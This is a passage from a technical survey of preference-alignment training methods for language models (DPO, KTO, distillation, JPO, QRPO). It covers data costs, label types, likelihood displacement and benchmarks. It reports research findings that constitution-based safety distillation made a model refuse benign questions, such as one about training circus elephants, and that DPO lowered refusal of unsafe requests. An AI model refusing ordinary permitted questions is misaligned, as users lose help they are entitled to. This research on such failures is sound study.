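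The teacher can be a larger model that has already had preference training. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) computes each token's training signal from the log-ratio of its probabilities under a DPO-trained teacher and under the same teacher before DPO. The student then needs only one response per prompt, although the teacher learned from pairs. The teacher can also be a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, which is called self-distillation. In *OSPD* (2026), which trains models to play characters, the teacher's prompt contains a profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the student's contains a summary of about 100.

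Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used self-distillation to give models a particular attitude to risk. They wanted models that would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but would still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model whose prompt contained a constitution, a list of statements such as "I am risk-averse". Without seeing the constitution, the student answered 960 open-ended prompts about decisions. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies directly on the benchmark's multiple-choice format, either to imitate 1,000 worked answers or with DPO on 600 pairs.

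When the researchers changed the format of the questions, for instance by requiring a tool call or replacing percentages with words such as "likely", the best distilled students on two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. The Qwen models trained on the benchmark's format did so 46% to 57% of the time. On two Gemma models, however, the models trained on the benchmark's format matched or beat the distilled students. The Qwen figures also overstate the typical benefit of distillation, because they come from the best of twelve constitutions, and the average Qwen student moved much less towards its teacher than the average Gemma student did. As a side effect, training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

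Self-distillation from a constitution can still use paired responses. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a teacher given the constitution writes one response and the student writes another without it. DPO then treats the teacher's response as preferred, so the method needs no human labels.

Copying a prompted teacher can also fail badly. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a safety constitution and distilled it into a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The table shows win rates against the starting model on one benchmark, where 50 means no change.

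| Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 64.5 | 25.0 |
| Self-distillation with KL in both directions | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 |

Wen and colleagues found that the constitution made the teacher's answers shorter and more likely to be refusals. Minimising KL(π_θ‖π_T) exaggerated the problem in the student, because it heavily penalises text to which the teacher assigns low probability. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and their cruelty, but the distilled model began by saying it couldn't help. Adding the opposite KL divergence where the teacher was uncertain restored most of the helpfulness but lost nearly all the gain in safety. GRPO, which learned from scores, avoided the trade-off here, though on another benchmark its rate of complying with safe requests fell from 95% to 52%. Wen and colleagues instead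 correct the teacher before distillation, by training it on a mixture of cautious and fuller answers. They report that this improves both safety and helpfulness over the baselines.

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) argues more generally that a teacher is rarely good enough to be the final target. It adds a reward to the objective, so that the best policy is the teacher's distribution tilted towards responses with higher rewards. This policy can be better than the teacher. However, computing its probabilities again requires an unknown normaliser, and the method returns to learning from preferences between responses.

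*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a form of distillation that fits a chatbot's user logs and needs neither labels nor a reward model. The teacher is the model itself after it has seen the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a program, receives one in Java and replies, "I wanted Python." With that reply in its prompt, the model gives the Java tokens a lower probability, and training lowers their probability without the reply too. Each record needs one response and one follow-up. The training signal depends on how well the model interprets the follow-up, and a user who leaves without replying provides none.

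## How much data each approach needs

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the assumption that a good-or-bad label might be a weaker signal than a comparison, but that developers could make up for this by collecting more labels, because such labels are cheaper and more abundant. Whether the extra labels do make up for it depends on what one counts. Preference training can involve labels from people, responses in the dataset, new responses generated by a model, and calls to a reward model or checking program. The table gives the number of each per prompt.

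| Method | Human labels | Responses collected | Responses generated | Reward calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 comparison | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| KTO, BCO, DRO-V | 1 label or score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| QRPO | 0 | 1 or more | 1 to 20 | 1 per response |
| REBEL | 0 | 0 | 2 per round | 1 per response |
| A*-PO | 0 | 0 | 8, then 1 per pass | 1 per response |

The zeros for human labels leave out any comparisons that went into the reward model.

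Human labels are usually the most expensive part. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats extra responses as relatively cheap and human preference labels as costly. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) spent $720 on 2,000 human comparisons (36 cents each) and $100 on about 50,000 from ChatGPT (0.2 cents each). A method that halves the number of responses but needs as many human labels therefore saves little money. When a program does the scoring, generating responses becomes the main expense, and A*-PO cut training time by up to half by generating fewer of them.

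A comparison also costs more than a rating. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid GPT-3.5 Turbo $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about twice as much per comparison as per rating. They requested each comparison twice, once with the responses in each order, so the price per query was almost the same. A person has to read two responses to compare them, so one human comparison might cost about as much as two thumbs-up-or-down labels.

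### KTO with fewer labels and fewer responses

*KTO* reports several experiments in which DPO was trained on n pairs, or n judgements about 2n responses, while KTO was trained on individual labels from the same data.

| What KTO trained on | Labels | Responses | KTO's result | DPO's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every UltraFeedback pair, split in two | 2n | 2n | 53.5 on GSM8K | 40.0 |
| One response per UltraFeedback prompt | n | n | 50.0 on GSM8K | 40.0 |
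| One response per OpenAssistant prompt | about 0.6n | about 0.6n | 63.1% win rate | 60.0% |
| All the undesirable responses and 10% of the desirable ones | 1.1n | 1.1n | At least as good as DPO | – |

Splitting every preference pair into two individually labeled responses gives the unpaired method the same number of responses as the paired method. Keeping only one response per UltraFeedback prompt gives both methods the same number of labels, and removing 90% of the desirable responses from the split data gives them nearly the same number.

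When KTO was trained on half its UltraFeedback data, its score fell by 3.5 points on GSM8K and by 2.7 on BIG-Bench Hard, where it still led DPO by 5.8. The two methods were within a point of each other on MMLU and on HumanEval, a programming test. KTO's lead on the reasoning tests probably comes more from its loss function than from the value of a single label, since most of that lead disappeared when KTO was trained on the full data with DPO's log σ curve.

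On OpenAssistant, keeping one response per prompt cut KTO's training data by 72% but lowered its win rate only from 65.2% to 63.1%. KTO still led DPO, but the margins of error are nearly 4 points either way, so that lead could easily be chance.

To test whether KTO benefits from having both halves of each pair, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90% of the desirable responses, which left most undesirable responses without a partner. They multiplied the weight of the remaining desirable responses by 13.33, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than its DPO counterpart. DPO was a weak baseline at this size, though, because in their earlier tests preference training of any kind, including DPO, gave models of up to 7 billion parameters practically no improvement over imitation.

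The more serious problem is that every one of these labels came from a comparison. A response was labelled "desirable" because someone, or GPT-4 in the case of UltraFeedback, had preferred it to another answer to the same prompt. Deleting the other answer afterwards does not save the work of comparing the two, and the remaining label still reflects how hard the prompt was. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that keeping one response per OpenAssistant prompt reproduces naturally unpaired data, because its writers worked independently of one another. The responses were written independently, but their labels still came from comparisons. The experiments therefore show that KTO's loss can do without the second response, but not that a user who saw only one response would have given an equally useful label.

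Single labels make some otherwise wasted responses usable. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), each DPO pair needs one program that passes its tests and one that fails, while KTO can use any program with a known result. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes four programs, all four fail in 66% of cases, leaving DPO without a pair. It is less clear how much KTO gains from those failures, since none of them is an example of a correct program.

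Extra labels also help less once there are many. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) combines labelled pairs with unpaired responses that the method labels itself. The method's length-corrected win rate was 30.0% with a tenth of UltraFeedback's labelled pairs and 32.4% with all 61,135. The other 55,000 comparisons added 2.4 points, so two methods trained on a dataset this large could score alike even if one used far more informative labels.

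### Do ratings agree with rankings?

KTO's labels came from comparisons, which would hardly matter if people's ratings reliably reproduced their rankings. Bansal, Dang and Grover tested whether they do, using responses from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 and separately compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons.

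| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The study found that ratings and rankings disagree about 60% of the time, mostly because one shows a tie where the other shows a preference. When both showed a preference, they matched 66% of the time. On direct comparisons, one annotator agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit given when only one side chose "equal". By the same scoring, people's ratings agreed with their own rankings 63% of the time, so switching between ratings and rankings changes the answer about as much as switching annotators does.

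Ties cause the larger loss of information. Ratings left 41% of the pairs tied, compared with 31% for direct comparison, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels would leave more. About 80% of the responses scored above the midpoint of the rating scale. If each response had an independent 80% chance of a thumbs-up, two responses would get the same label 68% of the time.

Bansal, Dang and Grover also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with those of an older OpenAI model, the unaided model won 33.9% of the time, the ratings version 39.2% and the rankings version 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for rankings. Each evaluation method favoured the version trained on the same kind of feedback, so the field's heavy reliance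 on pairwise win rates may favour training on rankings. The rankings also cost four times as much as the ratings.

When AI judges compare two responses directly, they often pick a winner even if both follow the instructions equally well. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of such responses that differed in style. The models gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when rating them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. In another test, making the losing response more assertive, wordy or flattering reversed 35% of the comparisons and 9% of the preferences based on scores. The scores may be more stable partly because they are coarse, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would be perfectly stable too. But single scores do carry information about human preferences. In *References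 Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), preferences inferred from scores of 1 to 5 matched human preferences 67.8% of the time on average for 11 open models, and 80.0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

More labels can compensate for random noise but not for a consistent bias, which doesn't average out. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, estimates from scores and comparisons improve at the same rate as labels are added, so if scores have twice the random error, roughly four times as many will make up for it. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) finds a theoretical advantage for comparisons when ratings are extremely biased, but no provable advantage when both kinds of feedback are equally biased and uncertain.

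### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators can compare answers to different prompts. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues asked them which of two responses better answered its own prompt. One pair consisted of a suggestion to bathe an itchy dog and a refusal to supply a chili recipe. Each had lost to another answer to its own prompt, but annotators still preferred the advice about the dog. When both responses in a pair had won or both had lost their original comparisons, annotators preferred one of them 71% of the time. They agreed with one another somewhat less than on same-prompt comparisons (62% versus 69% for summaries, and 68.8% versus 70.1% for dialogue).

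This kind of data needs one response per prompt and still yields comparisons. The difficulty is that V* no longer cancels, because the two prompts have different values. Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), the method the researchers propose, keeps the form of the DPO loss but uses the probability of the prompt and response together:

−log σ(β log[π_θ(x_w,y_w)/π_ref(x_w,y_w)] − β log[π_θ(x_l,y_l)/π_ref(x_l,y_l)])

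Each joint log-ratio is the response's log-ratio plus the prompt's log-ratio. The researchers call the prompt's part a correction factor, and it plays the same role as V*. The best joint distribution is π_ref(x,y) · exp(r(x,y)/β), divided by one constant for the whole dataset. Summing this over the responses to a prompt gives the prompt's reference probability multiplied by Z(x) and divided by that constant. So β times the prompt's log-ratio equals V*(x), up to a shift that is the same for every prompt and cancels. The model can store each prompt's value in the probability it gives to the prompt. It can then lower the probability of the answer with 80% approval on an easy prompt, even if that answer beats one with 40% approval on a hard prompt.

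The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on comparisons by ChatGPT, which also judged the results. JPO beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, but it used comparisons both within and across prompts, and so had twice as many labels. A fairer test kept the total number of comparisons equal, with half of JPO's made across prompts. JPO's summaries then beat the dataset's own 71.9% of the time, 4.2 points more than DPO's. With cross-prompt comparisons alone, JPO won 71.7% of the time.

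This is the best evidence that, with the same number of labels, one response per prompt can be enough, although the labels are still comparisons. The win rate rose from 42.4% with 100 comparisons to 71.7% with 9,000, but changed by less than one percentage point after the first 4,000. Some prompts are too different for their responses to be compared sensibly. The paper's example pairs a question about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, to which the better answer may be a refusal.

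### Whether negative labels carry more information

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that "undesirable" labels are more informative than "desirable" ones. If so, a log full of complaints could be more useful than its size suggests. What makes an answer good depends on the user, the context and many qualities at once, whereas errors such as false statements are separate and checkable. On this view, an "undesirable" label rules out a whole region of possible responses, while a "desirable" one only weakly points to a single good answer. Cheng draws on Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample refutes a general claim while no number of confirmations proves it, but presents no new experiments.

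The argument relies on an asymmetry between thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels that the labels themselves don't have. A thumbs-down rules out only the response it was given to, unless the model generalises to similar responses, and a model can generalise from a thumbs-up in the same way. In information theory, the rarer label carries more information. If 80% of responses get a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down carries 2.3 bits and a thumbs-up 0.3. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, a correct answer carries 4.3 bits and a wrong one 0.07.

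Cheng cites KTO as support and describes its weighting as loss-averse, although KTO usually works best when desirable responses get more weight than undesirable ones. Removing 90% of the desirable responses did little harm, but this doesn't clearly support Cheng's view, because reweighting gave the remaining ones a third more total weight than all the undesirable responses. The natural test would compare this harm with the harm from removing 90% of the undesirable responses instead.

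The case is stronger for Cheng's narrower proposal to use negative labels mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. Cheng accepts that they may not work well for helpfulness, creativity and tone. Cheng cites work on mathematics in which only penalising wrong answers matched standard reinforcement learning. This can happen when the starting model already gives correct answers a fair share of its probability, because suppressing wrong answers shifts probability to the remaining ones. PMPO showed that learning from bad examples alone also needs a penalty that controls where the probability goes.

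### Coverage and the number of comparisons

Even perfect labels help little if they are on the wrong responses. For example, if the optimal policy often uses a style of answer that the starting model writes once in a thousand attempts, most comparisons between the starting model's answers will not involve that style. Kim and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C, which is 1 when the data vary as much as the optimal policy's responses in every relevant way, and about 1,000 when they vary a thousandth as much in one of those ways.

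In the worst case, learning from a fixed set of comparisons between the starting policy's responses provably takes at least about C/ε² comparisons to bring the policy's parameters within a distance ε of the optimum. The 1/ε² comes from noise in the judgements, as in polling, where halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. The factor C is larger when the starting policy's responses provide poor coverage, and the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to it.

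On-policy DPO escapes the multiplication. The first batch still has to be large enough to overcome poor coverage, but it only has to point the policy roughly in the right direction. The improved policy then writes responses closer to the optimal ones, so the next batch is more informative. Each round shrinks the error by a constant factor, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The total is about the larger of

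R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

where R limits how far the optimal policy can be from the starting one. The table applies both formulas with C = 1,000 and R = 5, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Target error ε | Fixed comparisons | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.05 | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 250,000 |

Only the extra data needed to make up for poor coverage becomes logarithmic. At high precision, on-policy DPO also needs four times the data to halve the error, because its labels are just as noisy.

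Reward distillation removes that noise by learning from the difference between two scores. With n pairs, its error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so doubling the number of pairs halves the error. In the simplest setting, where the log-ratio is a weighted sum of d known features, about d informative pairs are enough to find the weights exactly, as in solving d equations for d unknowns.

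The proofs for DPO assume that the policy has this simple form and can represent the optimum, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that the scale of the rewards is limited. The distillation result allows more general policies, but it uses a different measure of coverage and requires that the policy be able to match the reward model. Training the policy on more responses does not remove errors in the reward model, and the data count excludes the comparisons used to train that model.

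The distillation results also use two responses per prompt. With only one, each prompt adds one equation and one new unknown, its value V*, so the equations can't determine the policy unless V* is obtained another way, as it is in DRO-V and QRPO. The fast rate proved for pairs therefore doesn't automatically apply to either method.

Kim and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the direction of the theory but don't test the predicted savings in labels. On summaries, on-policy DPO, which used fresh responses each round, kept improving for five rounds, while DPO that reused the first round's data stopped improving after one pass. But on-policy DPO also received newly labelled pairs in every round, about five times as many in total. In the chat experiment, on-policy distillation scored 44.0 on AlpacaEval after three rounds and on-policy DPO scored 45.4, so distillation's faster theoretical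 rate brought no visible advantage.

### Which rewards can one response per prompt teach?

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a finite number of labels is enough, a more basic question than how many are needed. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the reference policy has at least some fixed chance of writing a good one. The learner trains on several labelled responses to each prompt, then has to pick a good response from a new set of candidates without changing the policy.

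The amount of data needed depends on which reward functions are possible. In some collections of response pairs, each for some prompt, every way of choosing one winner per pair is consistent with a possible reward function that makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. Knowing the winners of some pairs in such a collection doesn't help predict the winner of another. Hanneke and colleagues call the size of the largest such collection the alignment dimension, and prove that learning is possible exactly when it is finite. Their learner converts the good-or-bad labels into comparisons, trains a model to predict the winner of each pair, and holds a tournament among the candidate responses.

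Comparing answers can be easier than scoring them. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers. The first is always good, and the second is good for some prompts and bad for others, with no pattern. No amount of data will teach a learner to score the second answer on new prompts, but the learner can always choose well by taking the first answer whenever it is among the candidates.

In August 2026 Hanneke and colleagues posed as an open problem which reward functions are learnable when each training prompt has only one labelled response. If ordinary classification can learn the reward functions, one response per prompt is enough in their setting. It is unclear whether one is enough in cases like the example, where the learner can choose correctly without being able to score every answer. Their tournament method needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt, and single-response data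 contain no such pairs. They conjecture that the alignment dimension may give the answer here too. A proof would show that single labels can suffice, but not how many are needed to replace a comparison.

### A test at equal labelling cost

Measuring how many single labels it takes to match one comparison requires labels that people gave in each form. The KTO experiments converted comparisons into single labels, and the HelpSteer2 experiment with BCO converted individual ratings into pairs for DPO, so in each case one method was trained on converted labels.

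A fair test would draw responses from one model and randomly assign raters to three tasks: comparing two answers to the same prompt, comparing answers to different prompts, and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one answer at a time. Each group would get the same number of paid hours, however many labels that produced. DPO would train on labels from the first task, JPO on those from the second, and KTO, BCO, PIPA and DRO-V on those from the third, with an equal search over learning rates and β. New raters would judge the trained models both by comparing and by scoring, since each way of judging may favour models trained on similar labels.

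The researchers would have to repeat this at several budgets, starting with a few hundred labels, because the differences could vanish with tens of thousands. Plotting quality against the number of labels would show how many single thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels match one comparison. Single labels would be a better use of raters' time if a rater could give more than that many in the time one comparison takes.

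## Which approach trains more stably

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss while making the preferred response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Suppose a model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.20, and all unrated responses a combined 0.50. The table shows two policies with the same DPO loss at β = 1.

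| | Before training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Rejected response | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.01 |
| Unrated responses | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.89 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both policies make the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss measures only this ratio. Under Policy 2, however, the preferred response's probability has fallen by two-thirds, and that probability has moved to text that nobody has judged.

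A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct. The better of two poor answers can have a reward below V*, and the optimal policy then makes both less likely. Disagreement among raters can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning its comparisons exceeds the chance the current policy implies. If people choose a response 60% of the time and the policy already implies 75%, its probability should fall. Displacement is harmful when the probability moves to something worse, a case Razin and colleagues call catastrophic.

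### Why the preferred response can fall

Several groups, including Pal and colleagues (2024), reported that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses often fall during DPO training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same on test data. Early explanations included limited model capacity and interactions between many examples or tokens. Razin and colleagues showed that neither was necessary by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

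| Model | Preferred and rejected words | Probability of preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

A DPO step on one pair can make the preferred word less likely, because the scores of different words in a language model share parameters. If each word had an independent score, the step would always make the preferred word more likely. Suppose the model places words on a scale of agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2, and scores each word by multiplying its position by an internal value h. If No is preferred to Never, DPO increases h, because the score of No minus the score of Never is h. Raising h by 1 adds 1 to the score of Yes, takes 1 from No and takes 2 from Never. No gains on Never, as intended, but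 Yes gains on both and can take probability from No.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, using what they call the CHES score. They trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets where the paired responses were more similar, and gained probability in the least similar sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

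Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals counted as better than answers. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal over another, much like No over Never. This failure is severe, but the setting makes it more likely. They note that DPO's success in general chat training suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

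### Remedies that keep the pairs

The simplest remedy is to remove pairs that are too similar. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding a term that imitates the preferred response, as Pal and colleagues and others had proposed, also prevented refusal rates from falling but raised them less than filtering did. Filtering is expensive if people supplied the labels, because it discarded at least 85% of the comparisons in this experiment.

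Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, change the loss instead. SLIME drops the reference policy and combines three terms:

- an imitation term, −0.1 · log π(y_w|x), which raises the probability of the preferred response
- a floor under each token t of the rejected response, 0.1 · [log(1 + e^(−log π(t) − 1.25))]^2.5
- a margin term, which pushes the two responses apart until their average log-probabilities per token differ by 1.5, and then stops

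The floor imposes a penalty of about 0.01 on a token with a probability of 50% and 2.1 on one with a probability of 1%. It is meant to keep the model from unlearning correct grammar and sound reasoning, since a rejected response usually contains plenty of both.

On three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench by 0.6 to 1.0 points out of 10. On Arena-Hard it was slightly ahead on two models and behind on the third, but the margins of error overlapped on all three. Removing the imitation term lowered the Gemma model's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15, while removing the floor lowered it to 5.74.

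These results support the imitation term but don't show why it works, because Afanasyev and Iov report benchmark scores but not the probabilities of the preferred responses. They also used only one setting per method. Gemma's Arena-Hard score fell from 7.6 before preference training to 0.7 after SimPO. They attribute the drop to unlearning, but an unsuitable setting could also have caused it.

### Would fixed targets prevent displacement?

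Matrenok and colleagues argue that absolute rewards prevent this drift because each response has its own target. Suppose the targets for the two rated responses in the first example are 0.45 and 0.045. Policy 1 meets them exactly. Under Policy 2, both log-ratios are 1.5 below their targets, so a squared loss would push them back up, while DPO's loss would be the same for both policies.

This protection requires an accurate value, V. The target log-ratio is (r − V)/β, so an error in V shifts every target for the prompt in the same direction. At β = 0.1, a V that is 0.1 too high multiplies both target probabilities by 0.37. They fall to 0.17 and 0.017, which leaves 0.82 for unrated responses, so the targets now cause displacement. A V that is 0.1 too low raises the preferred response's target to 1.22, above the maximum possible probability of 1.

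A value that moves during training also does little to keep the log-ratios from drifting. If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, DRO-V can restore a perfect fit by raising V. BCO's shift follows the average implicit reward down, so a uniform fall across the whole dataset leaves its loss unchanged once the shift has caught up. QRPO's V* is fixed, so it can't offset a fall this way. KTO's reference point can't go below zero, so KTO still pushes a good response's log-ratio back up after a fall, but more weakly the further it has fallen.

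Even a correct, fixed target doesn't control the side effects of an update. With equal weights, KTO's first update on a split pair has the same direction as DPO's, and the methods diverge only later. In the example with Yes, No and Never, that first update would therefore also make Yes more likely. Razin and colleagues' theory covers REBEL, which fits absolute score differences but still constrains only the gap between the two responses' scores. They leave KTO for future work.

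In QRPO's training runs with β = 0.1, preferred responses ended up more likely, as their targets required, but they first became less likely. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this early drop to the stronger push on the rejected responses. A much smaller β gave the best chat results, but at that value the targets themselves make both kinds of response less likely. Models trained this way improved quickly at first but later got sharply worse.

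Every method that learns from a fixed dataset leaves the probabilities of unrated responses free to change. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so fixing that response's probability exactly still leaves nearly all the probability unconstrained. Targets for rated responses can influence unrated ones only through how the model generalises.

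### Unequal labels, noisy reference points and strong pushes

A paired dataset contains exactly as many preferred responses as rejected ones, but a dataset of single labels need not be balanced. If most labels are thumbs-down, the updates mainly lower the probability of the recorded responses, and that probability shifts to unrated text, as in displacement. If most are thumbs-up, training becomes closer to imitation.

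Weights can balance good and bad labels over the whole dataset but not within each batch. Suppose 10% of the labels are good, each good label has a weight of 9 and each bad one a weight of 1, and a batch holds 32 responses. A batch with one good response has a total weight of 9 pushing up and 31 pushing down, while a batch with six has 54 pushing up and 26 pushing down. About one batch in six has at most one good response, and about one in eleven has six or more, so the balance keeps shifting during training. Putting the same number of good responses in every batch would prevent this.

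The noise in KTO's reference point is less serious. Suppose the mismatched log-ratios in a batch of four have a standard deviation of 20. Their average then has a standard error of 10, and an error of that size shifts every margin by 1 at β = 0.1. For a response with a margin of 0, this lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.20. That weakens the update but doesn't reverse it, whereas an error in V can reverse the update in methods that use a squared loss.

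Lowering a response's probability is riskier than raising it, because a probability can't exceed one but its logarithm has no lower limit. A response with a probability of 0.2 can become at most five times as likely, but it can easily become a million times less likely. Single-response methods therefore need something to limit the decrease, such as KTO's flattening curve, PMPO's KL penalty or a finite target. A finite target helps only if the model can reach it. At QRPO's best chat setting, β = 0.0003, a response that loses to its one reference response has a target log-ratio of about −3,300. For a 200-token response, this means making every token about 16 million times less likely. DPO also keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses, although more weakly as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens.

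### Length bias

Preference training often makes models wordier, because raters and reward models tend to rate longer answers higher. ArmoRM is a reward model trained to counteract this tendency. In the chat experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, QRPO and REBEL used ArmoRM's scores directly, while DPO and SimPO used preferences derived from them.

The researchers then compared the length of each trained model's answers with the length of the reference policy's answers to the same prompts. For DPO and SimPO, longer answers had higher implicit rewards. SimPO's answers were shorter overall than DPO's, but the trend was just as strong. QRPO and REBEL showed little or no such trend.

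REBEL also learns from pairs, so learning from pairs can't be the cause. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the correction in ArmoRM's scores is lost when they become preferences. That is plausible, because a preference label is the same whether a response wins by 0.001 or by 0.05. If longer answers often win by tiny amounts, DPO learns from each of those wins as if it were large. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the researchers compared the best model from each method, and those models differed in more than the loss.

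A model can still give long answers when length and implicit reward are only weakly linked. On UltraFeedback, the QRPO-trained Llama model won 65.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after. This was the largest drop for any method in these experiments, and it suggests that the model's answers were long.

### Stability over repeated rounds

Sampling fresh responses from the policy addresses displacement more directly than changing the loss does. If probability moves to a bad answer that nobody has rated, the policy will start to produce that answer, and the next round of labels can lower its probability again. One batch of the model's own responses isn't enough, since displacement occurred in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments even though the data came from the models themselves. Sampling has to continue as the policy changes, although OAPL tolerates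 delays of up to several hundred updates.

In January 2026 Kim and colleagues tracked four on-policy methods over repeated rounds. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose score started at 32.0. The second and fourth methods are the corrected forms of reward distillation, which stop the updates from compounding.

| Round | DPO | Preference distillation, original reference policy | REBEL | REBEL with calibrated rewards |
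|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| 4 | – | – | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| 5 | – | – | 42.9 | 44.1 |

Only REBEL's performance declined, but this happened after round three, when the DPO and preference distillation runs had already ended. Better evidence for DPO's stability is its steady improvement over five rounds on summaries, averaged over five runs.

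Fresh data greatly affected the chat scores. Offline DPO reached 41.3 after three passes and offline preference distillation 36.5, while REBEL reached only 33.9 after five. None of the on-policy methods noticeably damaged other abilities. For example, DPO's MMLU score rose from 66.8 to 67.1 and its GSM8K score from 75.9 to 77.3. Every method used two responses per prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether single-response methods would improve as steadily.

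### Benchmarks that treat the methods equally

Most comparisons between these methods come from the inventors of one of them. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, instead tuned eight losses with the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. Four were pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four were pointwise, meaning they separately raise the score of the preferred response and lower the score of the rejected response.

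On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise ones between 13.5 and 17.3. If the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise losses would take the top four places one time in 70. They also took the top four places on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On a 3-billion-parameter model, neither type clearly scored higher, and a pointwise loss, APO-Zero, had the highest win rate for summaries, at 92.6%.

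KTO was not among the eight, but APO-Zero's loss is the same as KTO's with equal weights and a reference point of zero. APO-Zero scored 17.3 on Arena-Hard, against DPO's 19.0, with overlapping margins of error. Cal-DPO, another of the pointwise losses, is close to a direct test of fixed targets. It adds squared terms to DPO that pull the log-ratio of every preferred response towards 1/(2β) and of every rejected response towards −1/(2β). Cal-DPO scored 15.2, so preventing displacement with the same targets for every prompt did not improve the model.

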